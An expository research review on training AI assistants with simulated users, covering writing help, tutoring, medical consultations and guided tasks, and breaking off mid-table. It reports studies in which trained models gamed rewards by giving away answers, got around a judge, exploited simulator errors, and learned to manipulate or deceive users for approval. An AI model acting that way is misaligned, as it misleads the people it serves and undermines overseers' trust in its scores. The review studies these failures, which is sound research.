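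So training against a model of people can improve scores that don't depend on anyone's opinion. But in both games, players share work toward a settled goal. A player with an unhelpful partner delivers fewer soups, but never has to decide whether to believe what the partner says.

### An experiment that varied only the simulated user

The closest equivalent for conversation is the work of Suh and colleagues, who trained assistants on open-ended requests, with two language models grading each conversation. They changed only the simulated user and kept the starting assistant, graders, grading instructions and training method the same, so any difference between the trained assistants should come from the simulated user they practiced with.

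Suh and colleagues compared three role-playing simulators with one trained simulator, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-player receives a goal and instructions to act as a human user and avoid being too detailed. Another starts with a real user's opening message and generates the rest. The third also receives a randomly chosen trait, such as being impatient and expecting fast answers. To build the trained simulator, they fine-tuned the model on users' messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done for UserLM-8b.

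The assistant was a small model with 3 billion parameters. To test it automatically, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held out of the public WildChat collection. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and other language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
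|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with a random trait | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Every simulator helped on this test, and the fine-tuned one helped most. Better role-playing, which took only a change of prompt, closed about half of the gap between the simple role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench may somewhat overstate the fine-tuned simulator's benefit because its conversations come from the same service as the simulator's training data, although no conversation appears in both.

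### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person got a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement to work on, chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, and the participant picked the better reply, briefly explained the choice and continued from that reply.

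| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. simple role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Simple role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the fine-tuned simulator clearly produced replies that people liked better, but the effect is modest. The win rate would be 58% if the trained assistant's reply were plainly better in 16 comparisons out of 100 and people picked at random in the other 84. Training with the simple role-player made no detectable difference, although the interval includes a small improvement.

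The study provides only limited evidence about role-playing, because Suh and colleagues tested only the simplest role-player with people, and it had also done worst on WildBench. An assistant trained with a role-player that has random traits might have beaten the untrained one. CollabLLM also trained with a role-player, though with a different reward, and people rated it slightly above its alternatives on the same three kinds of writing, so a well-designed reward may make up for some of a simulator's faults.

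The side-by-side format also limits what the votes mean. Because each conversation continued from the preferred reply, both assistants were often responding to a history that the other had partly written. Nobody worked through a whole document with one assistant, so the study can't show which assistant would have led to the better document. The confidence intervals reflect variation among conversations but not among training runs, so repeating the training with the same simulator might give a somewhat different win rate.

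Participants' explanations suggest that length and layout account for part of the preference. One person chose the assistant trained with the role-player for its "slightly longer letter." Another liked the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator because it divided a statement into sections with bold headings. Participants also described the latter assistant's writing as more personal and natural. That assistant tended to lose when the task called for brevity or a strict format.

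### No clear difference on mathematics and code

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the simple role-player on creative writing (by 12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The differences on mathematics and coding were not statistically significant.

Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and that practicing with a more realistic user doesn't change that. If so, realistic simulated users help most on tasks with no right answer to check, where developers have little training signal. The study could still have missed a smaller effect on the tasks it tested, because each subject includes only some of the 1,024 conversations.

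The breakdown by type of requirement is less encouraging for judgment-support tools. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator improved most over the untrained one at neutrality and cultural sensitivity, giving specific details and writing clearly. It did not improve significantly at getting numbers right, writing correct code or keeping to a requested length and format. The training seems to have made the assistant better at talking with people without making it right more often. An engineer deciding whether to ship would benefit from a clearer warning only if the warning was correct.

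### Larger simulators

A developer with more computing power could use a bigger model as the simulated user. Suh and colleagues tried this with both approaches, training the same small assistant each time.

| Simulated user | Size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player with a random trait, older model | 14 billion | 57.7% |
| Role-player with a random trait, newer model | 14 billion | 57.5% |
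| Role-player with a random trait, newer model | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 7 billion | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 14 billion | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 32 billion | 64.8% |

They conclude that increasing model size improves fine-tuned simulators but not role-players. Their explanation is that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more accurately. The larger fine-tuned model did predict real messages better.

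The contrast is probably less sharp than that. Assistants trained with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulators were nearly tied. Both kinds of simulator improved mainly between 14 and 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuned one by 3.3 percentage points and the role-player by 1.7. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter role-player 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. That narrowly excludes a tie, but a single result this close could be luck.

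Either way, the smallest simulator fine-tuned on records of real users produced an assistant at least as good as the one produced by the largest role-player, a model over four times its size. The smaller simulator also costs much less to run for hundreds of thousands of conversations.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to find out whether an assistant has merely adapted to the simulated user it trained with. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. One was a new simulator, used only for testing, that they fine-tuned on later conversations between people and different assistants. The table shows the average grade for each pairing, out of 100.

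| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simple role-player | Trained with the random-trait role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Random-trait role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

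All the trained assistants look equally good when the simple role-player acts as the user, but the new simulator separates them by almost 10 points. A developer who tested only with the role-player, as many earlier studies did with their own role-players, would see no reason to prefer one assistant to another.

Suh and colleagues found that the difference also grew as conversations went on. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the grades of the assistant trained with the role-player that begins with a real message fell faster at later turns than those of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When that role-player played the user, the grades of the assistant trained with it stayed about level. The role-player's follow-up messages are orderly and cooperative, so a longer conversation is hardly more difficult. In the study with people, the advantage of the assistant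 trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow at later turns, but each turn had too few votes to be sure.

Suh and colleagues propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. This method put the two assistants that people compared in the right order, but it badly overstated how much the weaker one had improved. That assistant, trained with the simple role-player, gained 20 points over the untrained one when tested with the same role-player and 12 points with the new simulator, yet people chose it only 50.6% of the time.

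A likely reason is that the test uses the same reward as the training, so an assistant that has learned what the graders reward will score better with any user. Changing the simulated user exposes habits that work only on one simulator, but not habits that work on the graders. The real users also did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects, which could explain some of the difference.

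Such tests are therefore useful for discarding weak candidates, but they are poor evidence that a tool benefits real people. The research institute Ai2 has built a tutoring benchmark with a simulated student, and *TutorMoments-Preview* recommends using it to refine a tutor before a study with users.

### Realism or variety

A fine-tuned simulator is more like real people and less predictable than a role-player. Either difference could explain why training with the fine-tuned simulator works better.

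Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that any sufficiently varied practice partner could have produced their result, whether or not it played like a person. Their model of human play was more random than an agent trained with itself, so an agent that practiced with it met a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because practicing with a population of agents, which should also have made an agent more adaptable, did not solve the problem. But they accepted that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

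The results of Suh and colleagues allow the same explanation, and they suggest that the fine-tuned simulator exposes the assistant to a broader range of behavior. Role-players with random traits were meant to add variety without human data, and they closed only part of the gap. This is only mild evidence that realism helps, because most prompted simulators behave alike and the random traits may have added little variety. The missing comparison is with simulated users whose behavior is as varied as real people's but unrealistic.

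The answer affects how much developers should spend on records of human behavior. Variety may well be enough to train an assistant to cope with vague requests and abrupt replies. It can't be enough for simulated uptake, where the score depends on what the simulated person decides, because a varied simulator that gets the odds of those decisions wrong would reward the wrong advice. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the simulated user only supplied the other side of the conversation, and separate models did the grading. The 58% win rate therefore supports using simulated users as conversation partners but is little evidence about using them to compute the reward.

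### A company's bet on simulated users

The company humans& has made this kind of training central to its work. *On joining humans&* (2026), an essay by one of its researchers, explains the attraction. It argues that current research leads naturally to AI systems that work unsupervised for longer and longer, which may be fine for tasks people can specify perfectly. But people often start a project without knowing what they want, and find out by trying things and thinking about them. The researcher also believes that people get a great deal of meaning from having control over their lives.

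In October and November 2026, humans& presented a user model called Persimmon, an assistant called Ampersand, and a teaching version of the assistant called Ampersand Tutor. It trains Ampersand in long simulations with Persimmon. Long simulations make sense if a badly trained assistant's weaknesses show up mainly in later turns, but they are harder to do well because the simulator has to stay realistic for the whole conversation.

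The experiments by Suh and colleagues suggest that Ampersand's scores with Persimmon playing the user would be weak evidence that it helps people, because Persimmon is also the simulator it trains with. In those experiments, an assistant trained with a simple role-player gained 20 points when tested with that same role-player, but the gain brought no detectable benefit to people. Scores with an unrelated simulator and unrelated graders would be better evidence, and results with people would be better still.

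Even a preference vote among real users would miss much of what the essay aims for. The essay connects the importance of human control to "AI slop" and argues that content is unlikely to be meaningful or enjoyable if its creator put little thought into it. A person who picks the better of two drafts may have put very little thought into either. To find out whether an assistant leaves people with more control, researchers would have to look at what the person contributed, and perhaps at whether the final piece reflects choices the person would defend.

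### Preferring an assistant and deciding better

People can like an assistant much better while their decisions barely change. The hints that Shu and colleagues trained on human preferences won 62.2% of votes, a larger share than any assistant won in the study with 283 people. But the hints hardly helped participants recognize machine-written posts.

An improvement in style can make decisions worse. Take again a tool that is right 85% of the time. Suppose training makes it more convincing but no more accurate, so that people follow both its right and its wrong advice 20 percentage points more often. Someone who is right 70% of the time without help becomes about 3 points more accurate. Someone who is right 90% of the time without help becomes about 1 point less accurate, because the extra advice they follow changes more of their answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Both might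 still vote for the new version because it is more convincing.

This affects how to interpret the votes, because the assistant that people preferred had become clearer and more specific but not significantly better with numbers or code. If the same were true of a tool that advises on shipping code, beginners would probably benefit and experts might not. A writing task can't show this difference because it has no right answer separate from what the participant prefers.

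A few studies have scored the decisions people made after using a model trained with simulated responses, and their results are more favorable to the idea than the preference votes. The clearest case is the other set of hints from Shu and colleagues, which came from a model trained on predicted decisions and did make people more accurate. Band and colleagues' training with simulated readers likewise helped human readers make better-calibrated forecasts.

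Liang and colleagues also tested their shopping chatbots with people. The version trained on simulated outcomes was better at helping users achieve their goals than the version trained on immediate satisfaction, and users rated it more highly, even though all the feedback in its training was simulated. At least in that setting, training on the consequences of a choice improved both satisfaction and decisions, which bears directly on the worry that the two conflict.

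These studies checked decisions against the true author of a post, the answer to a trivia question or a list of a product's features. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because they require no special expertise, but a personal statement has no answer key. Simulator-based training has helped people make better decisions on some narrow questions with known answers, while in some open-ended conversations the evidence is that people prefer the resulting assistant. An engineer's conversation with an adviser about whether to ship on the evening before a holiday is open-ended, but it also has consequences that someone could eventually score.

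Measuring decisions is harder than collecting votes, but not by as much as it might appear. Detecting a rise in the share of good decisions from 70% to 75% takes about 2,500 decisions in total across two versions of a tool. If each participant worked through ten separate cases, that would take 250 people, assuming ten decisions from one person were about as informative as one decision from each of ten people. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to compare drafts.

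## Advice with checkable outcomes in tutoring, medicine and guided tasks

Simulated uptake is most likely to work where a computer can check the result of what a person does. An answer key or a software model of a kitchen, for example, then provides the outcome score in the value-of-advice formula, so developers have to simulate only the person's response. Researchers have trained systems in roughly this way for tutoring, medicine and step-by-step guidance.

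### A tutor rewarded for the student's answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a student played by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The two exchange up to 16 messages about a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer. The student model then attempts the problem several times, and the tutor's reward starts from the share of attempts that are correct.

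With that reward alone, the tutor could simply tell the student the answer. So a language model also reads each conversation several times, checking for leaked answers and for unhelpful teaching. The full reward is

r = s − λ × (1 if any check fails, otherwise 0)

where s is the share of right answers and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the student always succeeds after hearing the answer and succeeds half the time after a good hint. With λ = 0, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.5. With λ = 0.75, telling earns 0.25 and hinting still earns 0.5.

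| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 gave away the answer about a third as often as the untrained one, and its student improved more than twice as much. In this test, a model from another company judged whether the tutors gave away the answer, so the drop did not come merely from exploiting the training judge's errors.

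In the λ = 0 row, training produced a tutor that did the student's work, even though the answer key was sound and the student's answers were checked automatically. The same problem could arise with simulated uptake in general, because a check on the result doesn't measure who did the thinking and so rewards an adviser for taking over. Preventing this required an LLM judge, and tutors trained with weak penalties still got around it, for example by leaving the student only to add 2 and 3.

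### A student who already knows the answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only problems that the student model had solved in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, because GRPO has no differences to learn from when the student model always solves a problem. A more capable student model would leave fewer problems to train on.

Choosing harder problems restores the signal, but the signal still doesn't measure teaching. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time already has the knowledge it needs, at least on a good attempt, so the tutor can raise that figure by getting it to slow down or check its arithmetic. A child who has never understood why dividing by a half makes a number bigger needs an explanation, and practice on the model may not teach the tutor to give one.

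The final test is also much easier than an exam. The student model answers the same problem with the whole conversation in view, so it doesn't have to remember anything or apply it to a new case. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on related problems would be a true measure of learning, and they did not try their tutor with real students. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) has an even shorter horizon. It rewards a tutor when the simulated student's next reply is correct, because the researchers could not reach enough real students.

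Real students can solve more problems with help without learning more from them. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another version, which had hints from teachers and instructions not to give answers away, raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well on the exam as students who had never had a chatbot.

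Neither chatbot had trained with simulated students, so the trial doesn't test the method. But it shows that success during or just after a tutoring session, which these rewards measure, can more than double without any gain in learning. A product such as Ampersand Tutor would need an exam of this kind to show that it teaches.

### Copying a particular student

A better simulated student would make a real student's mistakes and respond to teaching. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for each of 30 chess players, 15 English learners and 15 mathematics students. A single student leaves few records (the median learner in the English collection wrote three essays), so they first trained a shared model on many students and then adapted it to each one.

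The simulators received scores from 0 to 1 for fidelity and responsiveness. In chess, fidelity is how often the simulator picks the move the player made, and responsiveness is how often it switches to the better move after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Simulated chess player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
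| Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read advice | 0.45 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.4 follows advice well but doesn't make the student's mistakes, which is the problem of the student who already knows.

Unlike the fidelity scores, the responsiveness scores do not compare simulators with real players. A chess program chose the "better move" and a language model wrote the guidance, so no real player ever reacted to it. A simulator that followed every hint would get a perfect 1, though real players misread hints and sometimes prefer their own idea. Yang and colleagues argue that a simulator which ignores guidance is useless for training a tutor. One that follows guidance too readily is also a problem, because the tutor will be rewarded nearly as much for a poor explanation as for a good one. *PEARL* (2026) takes a step toward separating the two by modeling a simulated student's understanding apart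 from its choice of action.

Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim as the reward for training a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor as more accurate and more personal than both the tutor it started from and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. So the choice of simulated student noticeably affected the tutor. We don't know whether anybody's chess improved, though players' existing ratings would make that convenient to measure.

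### Consultations with simulated patients

Medicine is similarly attractive because a written case can come with a known diagnosis. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to hold online consultations, with the same kind of model playing the patient. They used about 57,000 invented cases covering 81 conditions. In one, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and says only that she takes a blood pressure pill. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause this swelling, but she names it only if asked, and a doctor who doesn't ask may well diagnose an allergy.

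Lin and Tomlin doubted that telling a simulated patient to hold back facts would achieve more than telling the doctor to ask more questions. ResidencyRL is fairly good evidence against that view. The withheld fact differed from case to case, and the model learned to ask a wider range of questions. Its score for taking a social and lifestyle history rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5. On an outside benchmark built from hospital records, it asked more questions than before, and its consultations lengthened from about 11 turns to 16.

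When a consultation ends, another Gemini model grades it against the written case. The management plan counts for a third of the main score and the diagnosis for two ninths. Communication, notes, history-taking and style make up the rest, and dangerous mistakes lower the score. Only part of the reward therefore depends on the known diagnosis, and an LLM judge decides how close the answer came.

| Test | Before training | After training |
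|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, ordinary patients | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good diagnosis, deliberately difficult patients | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed warning signs, difficult patients | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Correct diagnosis, outside benchmark from exam questions | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| Correct diagnosis, outside benchmark from hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The grading system that supplied the training reward also produced the scores in the first three rows, and Liévin and colleagues read those results mainly as proof that the model learned what it was rewarded for. With 200 cases for each figure, the confidence intervals for 81.0% and 88.0% overlap. The model also improved on both outside benchmarks, but neither gain is statistically significant.

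Clinicians' judgments are stronger evidence. In 97 blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model's consultation 87.6% of the time. They preferred its information-gathering 90.7% of the time and its diagnostic assessment 66.0%, so the larger improvement was in asking questions. The patients were still simulated, and Liévin and colleagues leave open whether the skill carries over to real ones.

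ResidencyRL also trains a different kind of system from a judgment-support tool. The simulated patient supplies information, while the model asks the questions, makes the diagnosis and writes the plan. The model's reward depends on all three. Some of the difficult patients resist going to the emergency room, but the score doesn't depend on whether they go.

A tool for clinicians would need a simulated physician who already had an opinion, perhaps that the swollen lips were caused by an allergy. The reward would depend on whether the physician's final diagnosis was correct, which could be checked against the answers in the 57,000 cases. A developer would lack a good model of how physicians respond when a machine contradicts them.

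### When the public asks for health advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested a system that advises while the person decides. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

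| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group, although the models nearly always identified the condition when given the full description. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always choose a condition the model had named.

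Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models on their own. That drop was just over half the size of the drop with real participants, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected people to do nearly twice as well as they did. This is the most direct evidence here that a simulated user can badly misjudge a decision even when the outcome score is indisputable.

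The models date from 2024, and the participants imagined symptoms rather than feeling them. Newer models probably ask better questions, and training like ResidencyRL's should help with that. It would do less to get patients to act on the model's conclusion, since ResidencyRL never rewards this.

ResidencyRL's training improved diagnosis but barely reduced the accuracy lost when a model has to question a patient. CRAFT-MD, one of the outside benchmarks used to test it, gives a model either the complete case or a simulated patient to question. Answering in its own words, the original Gemini model correctly diagnosed 81.3% of cases from the complete text, but only 58.1% by questioning the patient. Training raised these figures to 84.5% and 62.8%, which narrowed the gap from 23.2 percentage points to 21.7.

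### Guiding someone else's hands

Agents show a similar loss in customer service when the customer has to do part of the work. In the original tau-bench, only the agent could change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom problems in which the customer has tools too, so the agent may have to talk someone through a repair. The state of the shared system determines what the simulated customer can do and see, which keeps it from reporting a repair that hasn't happened. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they worked without one.

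*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the automatic check in the airline and shop tasks covers both the database and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. The check doesn't show whether the customer understood.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing the AI assistant only to speak. The assistant watches images of a simulated person who is cooking, tidying an apartment or changing the settings on a phone. The person may follow its guidance, argue or ignore it, and software works out the result and draws the next image. When a cooking task ends, the software checks whether the dish is right and was finished in time. This is very close to the formula for simulated uptake, with software scoring the outcome and a language model providing the person's behavior.

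To test whether an assistant catches mistakes, the software sometimes takes over the simulated person and makes them skip a step or plate raw food. The assistant has to notice and talk them out of it. But the software also tells the model playing the person that a mistake is under way as a test, and that model decides whether the assistant has identified it correctly. A real cook who forgets a step doesn't know it. The simulated person is therefore better placed to reject a wrong diagnosis during these tests, like the discerning user in the earlier example, which may make a fallible assistant look safer than it is.

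The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, got 53.5% of tasks finished in time on average, with 89.3% on phone settings, 57.1% in the kitchen and 14.2% in the apartment. Timing was a large part of the difficulty, because the assistant can't pause the task to think, as an agent working alone often can. These scores assume a short, fixed delay before the assistant's words arrive. When Zheng and colleagues used the models' real response times instead, Gemini 4 Argon's kitchen score, the highest under the fixed delay, fell from 60.9% to 33.1%.

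Changing the person while keeping the assistant the same had a large effect too.

| Model playing the cook | Finished in time | Finished eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% |

With 90 attempts per row, the differences among the first three rows could be chance, but the last row's result is too different for that. The smaller model in that row is the kind a developer with a limited budget would be tempted to use, and Zheng and colleagues suspect it had trouble following the complicated instructions for playing a person.

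### People who cook in silence

Zheng and colleagues also had 45 people play the kitchen game, which allows a rare comparison of how often real and simulated users act on advice. They measured this by counting how often a user picked up an ingredient soon after the assistant mentioned it.

| Behavior | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the assistant per 100 time steps | 0.39 | 11.70 |
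| Assistant's messages that get a prompt reply | 2% | 79% |
| Suggestions acted on, users with high trust in AI | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| Suggestions acted on, users with low trust in AI | 24.3% | 20.1% |

The simulated cooks talked 30 times as much as real ones but acted on suggestions about as often. So a simulator can imitate conversation poorly and still come close to real users on a measure of uptake, which is encouraging for anyone who needs only a partial model of the user. But the measure is crude, because it counts suggestions the cook was already about to follow and doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones. An LLM-assisted review of the conversations sorted the real cooks into high-trust and low-trust groups, so the groups may partly reflect how the cooks had responded to the assistant.

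Other results are less alike than their scores imply. Zheng and colleagues give the simulation 0.82 out of 1 for action efficiency because the difference between cautious and faster users was similarly small among real and simulated users. But the real users scored about 74 to 76% on efficiency, and the simulated users about 10 to 12%. The mistakes scheduled for the simulated users must account for some of that gap, since the real users made only their own mistakes.

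Zheng and colleagues then used the kitchen to train a small assistant. It earned 1 point if the dish succeeded and 0.30 for preventing a mistake, and lost a little for false alarms and long conversations. After 12 updates of 24 attempts each, the share of dishes finished in time rose from 33.3% to 42.2%. With a newer model as the cook, it rose only from 64.4% to 67.8%, within the variation between test runs. These tests reused recipes and kitchen layouts from training. On phone tasks that the assistant had not practiced, a similar training run brought no reliable gain. Success went from 27.8% to 25.6% with an ordinary simulated user and from 3.3% to 4.4% with a novice.

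Twelve updates are too few to judge the method, but the run shows that a developer can compute a reward from what a simulated person does with advice, and that an assistant can learn something from that reward. No one has yet used the trained assistant to help a real cook.

### A choice with no answer key

People can easily agree on whether a burrito is finished, but it is harder to agree on whether an AI system gave good advice to a 45-year-old nurse who asked whether to retrain as a teacher.

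| Part of the formula | A recipe in the simulated kitchen | The nurse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The software holds every detail | The nurse may not know some of what matters most |
| The possible actions | A fixed list | Open, since the conversation may turn up a part-time post that neither side had considered |
| The response to advice, and to none | Testable, because people can cook many times with and without help | Hard to test, because the nurse decides once |
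| The outcome score | The dish is right or wrong | No agreed score |

The first three rows are difficult but may be solvable. A developer could collect the decisions of many nurses, give advice to some of them at random and fit a model to the results. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't help with the last row. Suppose nursing rates 0.7 for income and 0.4 for meaning, while teaching rates 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose also that a cautious message from the system raises the chance that the nurse stays from 50% to 70%, and that the simulator predicts this exactly. If income carries 80% of the weight, staying in nursing scores 0.64 and leaving for teaching scores 0.48, so the message raises the expected score by 0.032. If income carries 30%, staying scores 0.49 and leaving scores 0.68, so the same message lowers the expected score by 0.038. Training would push the system toward caution in the first case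 and away from it in the second, and a developer couldn't tell from the nurse's predicted behavior which is right.

Public decisions also involve disagreement between people. When a city council considers closing a small hospital, taxpayers, nearby patients and staff would each weigh the consequences differently, and most of them never speak to the adviser. The council also decides only once, so nobody can average out luck over many decisions or see what the other choice would have led to.

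The nurse wants help largely with working out how much the income matters, which is a problem for a developer who asks for the weights at the start and scores the system by them. If a good conversation changes the weights, each message affects how its own outcome is scored, and GRPO has no common scale for comparing two messages.

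## How training can exploit errors in the simulated user

A developer can check a simulated user against thousands of recorded conversations, find only small errors, and still get a bad assistant from training with it. Those conversations only show how people responded to the advice they received. Training changes the assistant's advice and favors advice that the simulator scores too highly.

Suppose a simulated engineer postpones a release whenever a review mentions possible data loss. The simulator looks accurate because, in the records, reviewers mentioned data loss only for serious faults, and real engineers nearly always postponed the release. But an assistant in training can learn that mentioning data loss makes the simulated engineer postpone for any fault, and start mentioning it in every warning. Real engineers would soon ignore those mentions.

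Even random errors that average out to zero make the simulator overrate the replies that training favors. Suppose the assistant's possible replies are all equally good, and the simulator's score for each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The simulator will overrate the highest-scoring of 8 replies by about 0.07 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 0.16. Replies usually differ in real quality too, so part of the apparent gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine, about half if real quality varies as much as the errors do. But as the assistant improves, fewer real improvements remain, and errors make up more of the score that training can still gain.

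### How far a simulated score can be wrong

A simple bound on the damage depends on the simulator's error, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of replies. When the only replies are "ship" and "wait," it equals the difference in the probability of "ship." If the simulator chooses "ship" with probability 0.35 and real engineers choose it with probability 0.30, the distance is 0.05.

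Suppose every simulated reply is within a distance e of the real distribution, given the conversation so far, and a conversation of T turns ends with a score between 0 and 1. Let V_k be the expected score when a real person writes the first k replies and the simulator writes the rest. V_0 is then the fully simulated score and V_T the real one. V_(k−1) and V_k differ only in who writes reply k. Whatever that reply is, the expected final score after it lies between 0 and 1, so switching the writer changes the expected score by at most e. Adding up the T switches gives

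|V_T − V_0| ≤ T × e

Five turns with an error of 0.05 each therefore allow a total error of up to 0.25. (A slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − e)^T, gives 0.23.) The simulated score can be too high for one assistant and too low for another. If a trained assistant scores 0.80 with the simulator and the untrained one scores 0.50, their real scores could be 0.55 and 0.75.

This is a worst case, and errors on different turns often cancel out. But training makes that less likely, because an assistant scores highest when all the errors are in its favor.

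An e of 0.05 is also very demanding, because even the best detector could not tell a real reply from a simulated one more than 52.5% of the time when both are equally common. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers overstated interest after a sales pitch by 30 percentage points, so e was at least 0.30. Over four turns, the bound then exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A simulator can fail this test and still be useful, because e also counts differences in wording that don't affect the score. A low e is easier to achieve with a partial model that predicts only the final decision, since it has one turn and far fewer possible replies.

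The bound applies only if e holds on the conversations that the trained assistant produces, because that assistant writes half of every conversation in the derivation. Developers usually measure e on conversations with older assistants. Shu and colleagues' response model overestimated people's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the hints trained against it, so e averaged at least 0.075 on those hints.

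Suh and colleagues describe the same danger for their fine-tuned simulator. As the assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations missing from the simulator's training data, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit them. They suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a turn or two. That reduces T, but an assistant trained on such short simulations may never learn to ask a clarifying question whose benefit comes later. They also suggest retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the new assistant, which restores the condition on e but requires collecting human data again.

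### A rising reward and a falling score

*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives an example of over-optimization with a simulated user. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model to handle customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. As in tau-bench, the score came from an automatic check of the final database, so the agent could not earn a reward just by sounding helpful.

The experiment compared two versions of the same simulated customer. One ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's replies nearly the same every time, and the other at 1.0, which makes them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout.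 The agent trained with the varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

*LOGIGEN* attributes the fall to phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from the predictable customer. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the agent had grown used to one model's way of talking. In either case, the agent got worse with an unfamiliar customer, its training reward did not reveal the decline, and a sound check on the outcome did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 was also a simulated customer, so the size of the loss with real customers is unknown.

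### Assistants that learned to manipulate

When the simulated user's approval is the reward, an assistant can learn to manipulate or deceive, which is worse than picking up odd phrasings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings.

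| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
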